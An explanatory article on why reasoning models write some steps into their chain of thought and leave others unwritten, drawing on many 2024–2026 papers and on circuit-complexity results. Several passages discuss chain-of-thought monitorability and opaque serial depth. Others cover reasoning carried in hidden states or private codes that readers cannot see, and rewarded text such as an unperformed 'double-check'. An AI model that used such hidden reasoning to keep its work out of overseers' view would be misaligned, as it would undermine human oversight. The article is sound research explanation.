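# How language models select what to write in their chain of thought

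## What it means for a model to write its reasoning down

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Software around the network picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this to build a reply. A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to write out its working before its final answer. In this working, called the chain of thought, the model splits a problem into parts, does sums, and tries and drops approaches. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chain of thought brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, with far smaller or even negative effects elsewhere.

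Only a small part of a model's computation ends up in its chain of thought. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the larger model uses 49 billion parameters (the network's learned numbers) on each token. The visible result is one word or part of a word. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) lists this question among the open problems: "How do LLMs decide what information to externalize at each cycle?" A cycle is one run of the model over all the text so far, which produces one new token. To externalise information is to put it into the written tokens, where later cycles can read it as text.

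### One cycle, step by step

A token is the unit of text that a model takes as input and produces as output. It can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 in the DeepSeek models. At the start of a cycle, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the sequence. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the ones below it. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. The larger DeepSeek model has 61 layers and 7,168 numbers in each hidden state, or about 437,000 numbers for each token position.

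A layer does much of its work on one position at a time. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions, and only from earlier ones to later ones. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, works through a small example in which a customer-service program's text so far consists of the tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The layer computes a query vector at the last position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position. It multiplies the query with each key to get three similarity scores and turns these into weights that sum to one: 0.309 for "refund", 0.440 for "order" and 0.251 for "please". Then it adds up the three value vectors in those proportions. The hidden state above "please" now contains some information about orders and refunds.

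After the top layer, the network uses the hidden state at the last position to score each candidate for the next token. In the miniature case, that state is (1.0, 0.5) and the vocabulary has four entries, each a whole command for simplicity. Each entry has its own learned vector. The vector for the command to look up the order is (2.0, 1.0), so that command scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The commands to escalate the case, ask for clarification and deny the request score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

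The last step is sampling. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so the lookup command comes out about 64 times in a hundred. Before the softmax, the software can divide the scores by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the lookup command's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2.0 lowers it to 0.453. The software can also skip the draw and always take the top token. Sampling is the only random step in the cycle. The same tokens and weights give the same hidden states and scores, with one practical exception that Hydari and Iqbal describe. A server may process a request together with other users' requests, which can slightly change the results of the arithmetic and alter which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

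The model adds the chosen token to the sequence and then computes the next one. A choice among 128,000 tokens can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while the hidden states behind it contain hundreds of thousands of numbers. Some selection of what to write down is therefore unavoidable for any model and any problem.

### The written sequence as state

Levy and colleagues condense the loop into one line:

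S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(0) is the user's input, M is the model, and ⊕ appends the new token. M is a fixed function if its input includes the random seed used to sample the token. The formula holds for both reasoning tokens and answer tokens. DeepSeek models, for example, mark the start and end of the reasoning with a pair of special tokens, but they generate the reasoning and the answer in the same way. Levy and colleagues study reasoning tokens separately because they are trained differently. The answer has to present a solution to a reader, but when training scores only the answer, the tokens before it can be anything that helps produce it.

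Some researchers call the growing sequence a state, which in computer science means the information from which a process continues. Unlike a log, which records what happened, a state needs to hold only what the rest of the process requires, and many different histories can lead to the same state.

Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word, until the solution is written. The person would write down intermediate results, but might do several sums mentally and note only the last, or use abbreviations that mean nothing to a visitor. A visitor would therefore be wrong to take the board as a full account of the person's thinking. The words on the board correspond to reasoning tokens, and the ten seconds to the limited computation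 in each cycle.

The same paper gives a numerical example using the Catalan numbers, which turn up in many counting problems. The first is 1, and each later one is found by pairing the list so far with its reverse, multiplying each pair and adding the products. From 1, 1, 2, 5 the next is 1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1 = 14, and from 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 the next is 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. Suppose a small program M reads the numbers written so far, computes the next one and appends it. To reach the sixth Catalan number, it runs six times and leaves the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The sequence doesn't show which multiplications M did, and a reader can't work them out from it, because 42 is also 14 × 18/6, by another formula that needs only the last number and its place in the list.

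Levy and colleagues then describe a variant that runs three times. On each run it computes two further numbers and writes only the second. (They print its values as 1, 2, 5, but writing every second number gives 1, 5, 42.) It reaches the same answer as the first program but writes different numbers along the way. On its last run it reads 1 and 5, recovers the 2 that it never wrote, then computes 14 and then 42. This takes three sums, one after another, where the first program needed only one. Writing less therefore requires more computation per run, and a real model can do only a limited amount in one run. There are mathematical proofs about this limit. Within it, a model can reach 42 by writing either every number or every second number, so we can't predict which it will write from the fact that it reaches 42.

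Another variant changes the notation by adding ten to every number it writes and subtracting ten when it reads, so 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The sequence is complete, but a reader would misunderstand every number. Levy and colleagues therefore ask separately what information the tokens encode and whether the encoding stays consistent from problem to problem. The first question, which is about externalising, concerns what the model selects to write down.

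### What passes from one cycle to the next

Levy and colleagues call the token sequence the sole carrier of information between cycles. This is true in the strict sense that the hidden states at earlier positions contain nothing that one could not recompute from the tokens. But information a model leaves unwritten can still be available in the next cycle, because the network has hidden states at every position, including the earlier ones. Those earlier states stay the same because the tokens beneath them do, so in practice the software caches the keys and values that attention needs instead of recomputing them. If the cache is lost, the model can recompute it from the tokens, and DeepSeek's engineers rely on this. While a model generates text for training, their system logs each token as it appears, and after a fatal hardware error it rebuilds the cache by running the model over the logged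 tokens.

A model can still use a result it hasn't written down at later positions, but only in layers above the one that computed it. Suppose layer 20 computes an intermediate sum at some position, and the model writes the token "so" there. At the next position, layer 21 and the layers above it can use attention to retrieve the sum from the earlier hidden state. Layers 1 to 20 cannot, because standard attention connects positions only at the same depth, as *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains, and the sum did not yet exist at those layers of the earlier position. If the next step of the calculation takes until layer 40, only the layers above 40 are left for the step after that.

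Once a model writes a result as a token, the result enters at the bottom layer, so every layer can use it in the next cycle of computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes written text as the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Two channels therefore connect one cycle to the next: written tokens, which all layers can use, and attended hidden states, which only layers above the one that produced the result can use. Pan and colleagues report work in which researchers identified attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) that attend to tokens the model wrote earlier and carry interim results forward. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5".

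A model that relies on hidden states alone can fail at two-hop questions, such as which currency people use in the country whose capital is Lima. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that when a model must answer such a question at once, its lower layers identify the unwritten middle term, here Peru, and its upper layers use it to find the answer. The researchers suspected that some answers were wrong because the middle term came too late, in layers that no longer held the knowledge for the second hop. When they fed a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, the model often gave the correct answer. Writing the word "Peru" would also make the middle term available to the lower layers, without any intervention.

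In experiments, how much models prepare in their hidden states for later tokens has varied with model size and task. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compared ordinary training with training in which errors on later tokens could not adjust the hidden states at earlier positions. It found little sign of deliberate preparation in small models such as GPT-2, and more in larger ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that hidden states held information mainly about the next few tokens when the text followed a formal grammar, but a good deal about more distant tokens when the model had to find a path.

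Some newer designs lift the standard design's limit on the hidden channel. Xiong and colleagues let each layer also read the outputs of the same layer and all deeper layers at the previous position. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seventeen tests from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent and increased the computation needed to generate text by about 1.1 per cent. Such a gain from so little extra computation suggests that ordinary models hold useful results that their lower layers cannot reach. Other ways around the limit include recurrent networks and models that feed a hidden state back as the next input in place of a token. DeepSeek instead narrowed the hidden channel to save memory. Outside a window of the last 128 tokens, attention works on compressed entries, each made from a group of 4 or 128 tokens.

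Deleting tokens closes both channels. In ordinary conversation, the DeepSeek models drop the reasoning from earlier turns when the user sends a new message and continue from the remaining text. They keep the reasoning when they work with tools.

### What "decide" can mean

The way a language model works does not imply that it decides what to write in the everyday sense of weighing options and settling on one. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a standard network does not search or branch within a cycle; it applies the same layers in the same order and ends with a list of scores. Those scores are for tokens, and the design includes no step that lists the pieces of information in the hidden states and ranks them for writing, though training might have produced something that works like one. A statement such as "the journey takes 42 minutes" needs several tokens and so several cycles, and the highest-scoring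 token in the first cycle may be just "the".

"Decide" can mean selecting a token in a single cycle. The network scores the possible next tokens based on the text so far, and a random draw weighted by those scores picks one, which may not be the most likely. Explaining the selection means identifying the particular hidden states behind it and allowing for chance, since a token with a probability of 0.2 is picked one time in five on average.

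The word can also refer to the learned policy, the fixed mapping from any text so far to the probabilities of the next token, which is set by the model's weights. Whether a model tends to write out the carried digits in a long addition is a fact about its policy, and it takes many samples to establish. Training produced this policy by making some ways of writing more probable than others, and "what decided this" may be a question about that training.

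The DeepSeek models show how what a model writes can change while its policy stays the same. Pretraining fitted the networks to at least 32 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable, then produced specialist models, with different length penalties for different reasoning modes, and the final model learned from more than ten such specialists. In the most thorough mode, the software also places an instruction at the start of the input that calls for every intermediate step in writing. If the model then writes a step it would otherwise have skipped, it does so because the text so far is different, while the policy is unchanged.

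Brown-Cohen and colleagues distinguish the pressures that training puts on the chain of thought. Pretraining on human writing, and later training on human approval, push the text towards what people would write or like to read. Reasoning training adds an incentive for the chain of thought to be useful in solving hard problems. They judge, without measuring it, that pretraining has so far shaped the chain of thought more, and that a large increase in reasoning training could reverse this. Levy and colleagues propose a related hypothesis, that the large amount of natural language in training biases models towards using words in line with their ordinary meaning. Even if both are right about where a writing habit comes from, what triggers it in a given cycle would remain an open question. The five main explanations of what models write differ in which of these questions they address.

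## Five possible explanations and what each predicts

An ordinary language model writes a token at the end of every cycle, so it has no step for deciding whether to write. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds such a step in a system called VITAL. A small extra network, called a gate, turns the hidden state at the last position into a number between 0 and 1. If the number reaches a set threshold, the model writes a token as usual. Otherwise it writes nothing, and the hidden state becomes the input to the next cycle. Computation in hidden states whose result never reaches the text is called latent computation.

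Zhou and colleagues trained the gate in two stages to control when it opened. First, they took worked solutions and had a separate program, trained on GPT-4's judgements, score the importance of each token. They kept the top fifth of the tokens in every step, replaced each run of other tokens with a single silent cycle, and trained the gate to reproduce the pattern. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus that grew as the reasoning got shorter.

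Both a trigger and an origin explain why VITAL writes "80" at a given point. The trigger is that the gate's output for that hidden state passed the threshold, and the origin is that training had shaped the gate to open for states of that kind. Ordinary reasoning models have no built-in gate, so researchers have to infer both. Of the five explanations below, the imitation and reward accounts concern the origin of a writing habit, and the need, access and uncertainty accounts concern its trigger. Researchers rarely hold any of these positions in pure form.

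### Where a writing habit comes from

On the imitation account, a model writes what would appear at that point in the texts it learned from. Pretraining text includes many worked solutions, which show some steps and skip others, so a model that predicts them has also learned which steps usually appear. If textbooks show the carried digit in a long addition, the model will write it too, whether or not it needs the digit to find the answer.

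Levy and colleagues hypothesise that models use words in their ordinary sense, because a private code might depart from the training texts or require extra computation that pretraining does not favour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, also attribute a strong "natural language prior" to pretraining. Both arguments are about what the words mean, for example that the token "eighty" probably stands for eighty. The full imitation account also covers which results the model writes down. A model could use every word in its ordinary sense and still write down different steps from those a person would.

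Human writing can't be the only source of what models write in their chain of thought. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo, et al., 2026) reports word counts for a training set of 800 solutions collected from DeepSeek R1 and two other reasoning models. "Wait" appears 77 times per solution on average, and few people write like that. A model trained on this set is still imitating, but it imitates other models, and their habit of writing "wait" so often must have begun somewhere else.

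The obvious explanation is the reward account, on which a model writes whatever reinforcement learning happened to strengthen. The training signal is often an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, not the reasoning text. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, software checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above the group's average. The method doesn't distinguish the tokens that helped from those that didn't. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and "let me double-check" occurs in three of the successes and one of the failures. Training will tend to make the phrase more probable, even if the model checked nothing in any of those attempts.

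Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought in this kind of training to the model's internal activations, because the reward shapes both only through their contribution to the answer. This implies a mild version of the reward account, in which training mostly strengthens useful text because, over many problems, useful steps accompany success more often than useless ones. The strong version is that much of the text has no present use. The post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls such text vestigial, meaning that it has lost its function, and reports that a loan-assessing model still mostly followed its trained bias when it had to answer immediately. Another post, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, attributes R1's occasional gibberish to reinforcement learning, because the model DeepSeek built R1 from almost never produces any.

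### What prompts a model to write at a given step

According to the need account, a model writes what it cannot compute, or cannot keep available, without writing. Every problem has a serial depth, the number of operations that must run one after another because each depends on the previous result. If that number exceeds what the layers can do in one cycle, the model has to write something before it reaches the answer. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud and distinguish it from propensity, a tendency to write reasoning even when the task doesn't require it. In the strong form of the need account, necessity explains nearly all of the text.

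*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a critique of treating chains of thought as explanations, describes a bold version of this view, in which the written steps are the model's computation and not a report of it. Levy and colleagues claim less, treating the text as a state. Neither argument limits what a model writes. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which describes language models as a kind of Turing machine, allows that later computation may ignore the written steps. A researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) says one can remove a lot of the text.

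Need has the advantage that researchers can measure it separately from the text. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) define it in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* as a model's accuracy with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately. They found that models often wrote out their work on hints they could have decoded without a chain of thought, and they conjecture that later training entrenches this habit. Their measure doesn't distinguish between needing the content of a written step and needing only the extra computation that writing provides. Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, improve answers on some tasks even though they contain nothing about the problem.

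According to the access account, only some of the information in a model's hidden state is in a form that readily raises the score of a particular word, and the model writes from that part. One candidate for that part is the J-space, the set of internal representations that on average dispose a model to say particular words. Pan and colleagues give a similar account, describing the chain of thought as a "lossy projection" of the hidden states. A model may pursue several routes to an answer at once, such as a remembered fact, a rule of thumb and a calculation, while the text presents only one.

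*Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) explains the same limit in terms of vocabulary. It describes reasoning tokens as discretised pieces of hidden-state information and argues that a chain of thought can express only as much as its language can. On this view, a model with symbols only for biological sequences could compute a great deal but have almost no way to write it down. Applied strictly to ordinary models, the access account implies that a model will omit a needed result if it isn't sayable, and may write a useless result simply because it is sayable. However, the account becomes circular if the only evidence that something was sayable is that the model wrote it, because any text would then fit. To test the account, researchers have to identify the sayable content in the hidden states before the model writes it.

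According to the uncertainty account, models write where the next move or the answer is unsettled. Kim and colleagues give the most developed version. They divide reasoning text into procedural steps, which advance the calculation, and "epistemic verbalization", which puts doubt into words, as in "Wait, is that correct?" They measure uncertainty about the answer as entropy, so four equally likely answers count as 2 bits and two count as 1 bit. Once the model has written down a doubt, later cycles can act on it, so the model may go back and find an error that no visible contradiction had exposed.

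They also try to bound how long this takes. Let H be the starting uncertainty, ρ the lowest probability of writing a doubt at any step before the answer counts as settled, and δ the least amount by which each doubt reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty then falls by at least ρδ per step on average, and it can't fall by more than H in total, so the expected number of steps is at most H/(ρδ). With 2 bits at the start, a 5 per cent chance of doubt at each step and a reduction of 0.1 bits per doubt, the bound is 2/0.005, or 400 steps. The bound in their paper is tighter because they first subtract the level that counts as settled from H, but they overlook that the last doubt can take uncertainty below that level. Both bounds depend on the assumptions that every written doubt reduces uncertainty by a fixed minimum and that no other step increases it. Kim and colleagues further argue that unwritten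 doubt cannot influence later text. That claim is too strong, because attention lets later cycles read earlier hidden states.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often go on writing well after their answer has become stable. This is evidence against the claim that models write only while the answer is unsettled. It doesn't rule out the looser claim that they write while their next move is unsettled, because a model may still be unsure how to phrase or check an answer it has already reached.

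### Which explanations can hold together

An explanation of where a model learned to write a line and an explanation of what triggers that line can both be true. People write "hmm" when they are stuck, so a model that imitates them well would learn to write it when it is uncertain. Kim and colleagues combine the two explanations, treating written doubt both as a response to uncertainty and as a "linguistic habit" that 800 training examples can instil or suppress. Explanations based on reward and need are also compatible. If a model fails whenever it leaves out an interim result, its successful attempts will contain that result, and training will reinforce writing it.

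Imitation and need are harder to reconcile. Human authors write down what they or their readers can't hold in mind, and those limits differ from a network's, so a model that imitates them might copy steps it doesn't need and skip steps it does. VITAL shows that imitation and reward can also work in sequence, since its gate learned first from labelled solutions and then from a reward. In such cases, it is unclear how much each contributed to a particular habit.

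The need and access explanations can be combined if a model writes down the results that it needs and can put into words. They conflict over a result that the model needs but can't put into words. Need and uncertainty often coincide, because an unfinished calculation leaves the model unsure of the answer. Their predictions differ when a model is sure of an intermediate result but must keep it for later. The need explanation then predicts that the model will write the result down, while the uncertainty explanation gives no reason to expect this.

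### Three hypotheses about what does the work

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, asks a neighbouring question: when a model reasons its way to an answer, what carries the reasoning? He separates three things that most experiments change together. S is the meaning of the written text, Z is the path of hidden states that carry the interim results, and B is the budget of serial computation, whatever form it takes. Each gives a hypothesis:

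- H2: the written text mainly carries the reasoning. Changing what a step says should then have the strongest effect on the answer, and the model should settle on its answer in step with the text.
- H1: hidden states mainly carry it, and the text is only a "partial interface". The model should often settle on an answer before writing it or without writing it, and changes to hidden states should alter the reasoning even where the text is partial or misleading.
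- H0: most of the gain comes from extra computation. Other ways of spending the same budget should work about as well as meaningful text.

Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions to tell these explanations apart. The first is a baseline. The second changes the meaning of a written step, and the third uses text of the same length without the relevant meaning. The fourth alters selected hidden states, and the fifth makes a sham alteration that takes the same amount of computation. The sixth only adds computation. If changing the meaning has an effect that the equal-length text doesn't reproduce, the result favours H2. If altering the hidden states has an effect that the sham doesn't reproduce, the result favours H1. If extra computation alone recovers most of the gains, the result favours H0. Wang adopts H1 as a default rather than a general rule, because the best-supported hypothesis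 in his tests varied with the type of task.

None of the three hypotheses predicts which steps a model will write, but each affects how likely each of the five accounts is. The version of the need account in which the model needs a step's content depends on H2 holding for the task. If H0 holds, the model needs the computation that comes with writing, but almost any text will do, so imitation or reward determines the wording. H1 allows for the access account but doesn't establish it, because hidden states could carry all the reasoning while the model writes a conventional textbook solution.

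### What each account predicts

The table gives the consequences of each account if it were the whole explanation. Mixtures predict something in between.

| Question | Need | Imitation | Reward | Access | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model write steps it could do silently? | No | Yes, where its training texts show them | Yes, if they accompanied rewarded answers | Yes, if they are sayable | Only where something is unsettled |
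| Does it write less on the same problem as it gets abler? | Yes | No, unless the texts it learns from change | Only if the reward favours brevity | Not necessarily; more may become sayable | Yes, as fewer points stay open |
| Does the text change when only the reward changes? | Only if the model's silent abilities change | Hardly | Yes, including steps that don't affect the answer | Only if the sayable content changes | Only if the model's uncertainty changes |
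| Does writing follow what is sayable internally? | No, it follows what the next steps require | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence | Yes | Only for open points |
| Does it cluster at points of uncertainty? | Where an unfinished calculation causes the uncertainty | Where writers of the training texts hesitate | Only if that paid off in training | No | Yes |

Developers give more capable models harder problems, so longer chains of thought in newer models don't refute the need account. A fair test of the second question keeps the problem fixed and checks that the newer model can do more of it without writing it out. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) warns more generally against treating the tokens as computation that adapts to a problem's complexity.

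The third question is similarly complicated, because almost every account predicts that a brevity bonus like the one Zhou and colleagues used will shorten the text if the bonus is large enough. But a model under that pressure may also learn to do more in its hidden states, and then it needs less text. A change in the text with no change in accuracy without writing would be the strongest evidence for the reward account.

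### One problem, five next lines

The following problem and the lines after it are an invented illustration, not the output of any model. A tank holds 240 litres and is one-third full. A pump adds 15 litres a minute, and a leak lets out 5. How long until the tank is full? The answer is 16 minutes: 160 litres remain to be filled, at 10 litres a minute. Suppose that a model has written "One-third of 240 is 80." The next line might be:

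- Need: "160 ÷ 10". This assumes that the model can do both subtractions silently but can't also divide in the same cycle. It writes the two figures that the division requires and nothing else.
- Imitation: "So the tank still needs 240 − 80 = 160 litres." A textbook would have this line, in a full sentence, even if the model had the figure already.
- Reward: "Let me double-check: 240 ÷ 3 = 80. Yes." In this model's training, such checks happened to accompany correct answers.
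- Access: "The net flow is 10 litres a minute." The idea of a net flow has a ready phrase. The hidden states may also contain a rough sense that the answer is under twenty, but not in a form that leads to words.
- Uncertainty: "Wait, does the leak run while the pump is on?" The wording of the problem leaves this open, and nothing else in it is in doubt.

### Why the text alone cannot separate the accounts

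A real model could write any of these lines for any of the five reasons. The textbook sentence about 160 litres also records a figure that the model may need. The question about the leak could come from uncertainty, from other people's solutions or from a rewarded habit of writing "wait". Levy and colleagues add that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could encode something other than reconsideration for later cycles.

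The explanations differ on whether the model could have continued without a given line, and whether it would have written that line after different training. A single text can't settle either question. Different computations can also produce the same text, as the Catalan programs showed. Omissions are even harder to interpret, because a missing step may have been unnecessary, impossible to put into words, or not customarily written down.

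*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a conference paper on R1's garbled text, considers a hidden code, vestigial tokens and accidents of training as possible explanations. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought* suggests another, that nonsense might help a model break out of a repetitive pattern. The same garbled text fits all four explanations. The conference paper's experiment is more informative, because cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible lowered accuracy by 53 per cent, which suggests that the garbled part contributes something. The result doesn't show whether the model needed those particular tokens or only the extra computation.

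## Theory: what a model cannot compute without writing

The need account holds only if some problems take more sequential steps than a model can perform in a single cycle. Such problems exist because a model has a fixed number of layers. A longer problem gives those layers more positions to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

Each written token is fed back in at the bottom layer, so a calculation can go through all the layers 50 times over 50 tokens, provided that each token carries the information needed for the next pass. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out a related difficulty with searches, where both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has been found so far. A single pass goes through the same layers whether the case is easy or hard, but a model that writes can continue for as long as necessary.

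### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in places 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in place 1. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 2 and 4. A model that writes the ball's place after each swap writes 3, 4, 4, 2, repeating the 4 because the third swap doesn't move the ball. Each entry requires only the previous entry and the next swap, so the work per entry stays the same for a series of any length.

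With two cups, a model would never need to write, because the ball's position depends only on whether the number of swaps is even or odd, and layers can count swaps in parallel. With five cups, the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts in place 1, swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves it to place 3, while the reverse order leaves it in place 2. For three or four cups, there is still a method whose depth stays fixed as the number of swaps grows. Five is the smallest number of cups for which no such method is known, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

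A model can still follow a short series silently by combining swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes six rounds for 64 swaps. The model has to keep track of more information than it would when writing, because a block from the middle of the series has to work for every place the ball might be when the block begins. It must therefore represent how the block rearranges all five cups, which is one of 120 possibilities, while each entry in the written list is one of only five places.

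*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many moves small transformers can follow in a closely related problem. Each move was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the network had to name the combined result. Without writing anything, networks that had been shown the correct running result at every position during training followed about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These limits stayed about the same for longer inputs. Doubling the number of layers raised the limit nearly fourfold, which suggests that the networks combined moves in parallel to some extent.

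A four-layer network of this kind therefore needs to write only the answer for a series of 20 moves, but has to write more for 128. If it can handle 30 moves in a cycle, it could in principle write the running result after moves 30, 60, 90 and 120 and work out the last eight without writing. In practice, He and colleagues found that networks trained to write only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing, while networks that wrote one result per move were always right. Depth can't explain this failure, since four layers were enough to follow 30 moves, so training is the likelier cause. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, did get a network to solve series of 64 moves with 32 written results, but not with 16. They tried two training methods, one of which gradually removes steps from a full chain, and reported the better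 result.

Writing down the running result is one of several methods that would work. A network could instead write down how each block of 30 moves rearranges the objects, then combine those rearrangements at the end. It could also write either the running results or the rearrangements in a private code.

### How much writing allows how much computation

The proofs compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. One cycle of a transformer corresponds to a circuit whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. In the usual analysis, the circuit can also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

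Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of tokens a model may write before answering. For an input of length n, their results are as follows:

| Tokens written before the answer | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more at most; still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
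| In proportion to n | Also anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input, including the cups |
| In proportion to n² | Also the route problem |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in this table assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text length. Several also rest on widely believed conjectures, for example that TC⁰ doesn't contain the five-cup problem. The positive results also assume that each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and gives the others none, and that the normalisation step inside each layer is slightly more general than usual.

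Merrill and Sabharwal prove the positive results by describing what the transformer writes. To simulate a machine with a fixed number of states, it writes the current state after each input symbol, which for the cups is the list of places. To simulate a general computer with a memory, it writes only the change at each step, meaning the new symbol and the direction the machine moves, rather than the whole memory. It later recovers the contents of a memory cell by finding the latest change to that cell. A reader can reconstruct the memory from the full sequence of tokens, but not from any single entry.

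Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume that precision stays fixed as the text grows, as it does in real networks, which use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Under this assumption, a transformer that writes nothing is weaker still and can't even reproduce a majority gate for inputs of every length. With T written tokens, some transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. The proof allows a different transformer for each input length, and the hidden states must get wider, but only with the logarithm of that length. If the number of written tokens also grows only with the logarithm of the input length, writing them adds no computational power in this setting.

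The same researchers trained transformers on four tasks. One was addition that keeps only the remainder after division, for which a single layer was enough in the simplest case. The other three were combining rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit, which theorists believe are all serial. On these three, the networks needed a great many layers or failed when they wrote no steps, but succeeded with slightly more than the minimum number of layers when they did.

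These theorems concern solving every input correctly, so a model that writes nothing might still be right nearly all the time. He and colleagues rule this out for some problems. They define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. For their version of the cups, the ceiling falls to 1 in 60, the same as guessing, once the series is long enough for the circuit in question. They also prove that no transformer can exceed the ceiling if its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on what the chain said.

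That result also applies to filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Because the dots are known in advance, one pass over the question and the dots does everything that the model could have done by writing them one at a time. The dots allow more parallel computation but add no serial steps. This rules out the hypothesis that any text of the right length would be enough for long serial problems, though filler can still help with problems that the model can work on in parallel.

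The theorems give less information about the smallest sufficient number of tokens. He and colleagues show that, on such tasks, the tokens of a successful chain must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input, so no training method can compress the chain to a fixed length. For the cups, the number of tokens must grow faster than log n if the usual conjecture holds, and n tokens are enough. These results describe how the number grows, so they can't be used to calculate how many tokens a series of 100 swaps requires.

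### Opaque serial depth

The theorems treat a network's depth as fixed but don't specify its size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify it with a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do between points whose content people can read. They count every token in an ordinary transformer as readable, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one cycle.

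They define depth using circuits whose gates either combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without this size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a circuit could store all the answers in a huge table. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so they calculate the depth of the network as built, which is an upper bound.

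An operation applied to each number separately adds 1 to the depth. Summing n numbers takes log₂ n rounds of pairwise addition, rounded up, and each round adds 1. For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a function, which adds 2. The second multiplies, sums four numbers in two rounds and applies a function, which adds 4. The output multiplies and sums four numbers, which adds 3.

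The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 169. The other four can attend to the whole text, and each adds 181 at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. Looking up the input token, the final normalisation and scoring the vocabulary add another 48:

22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

The upper bounds for the family are:

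| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Text length hardly affects these figures. Doubling the text adds only 8 to the depth of the smallest model.

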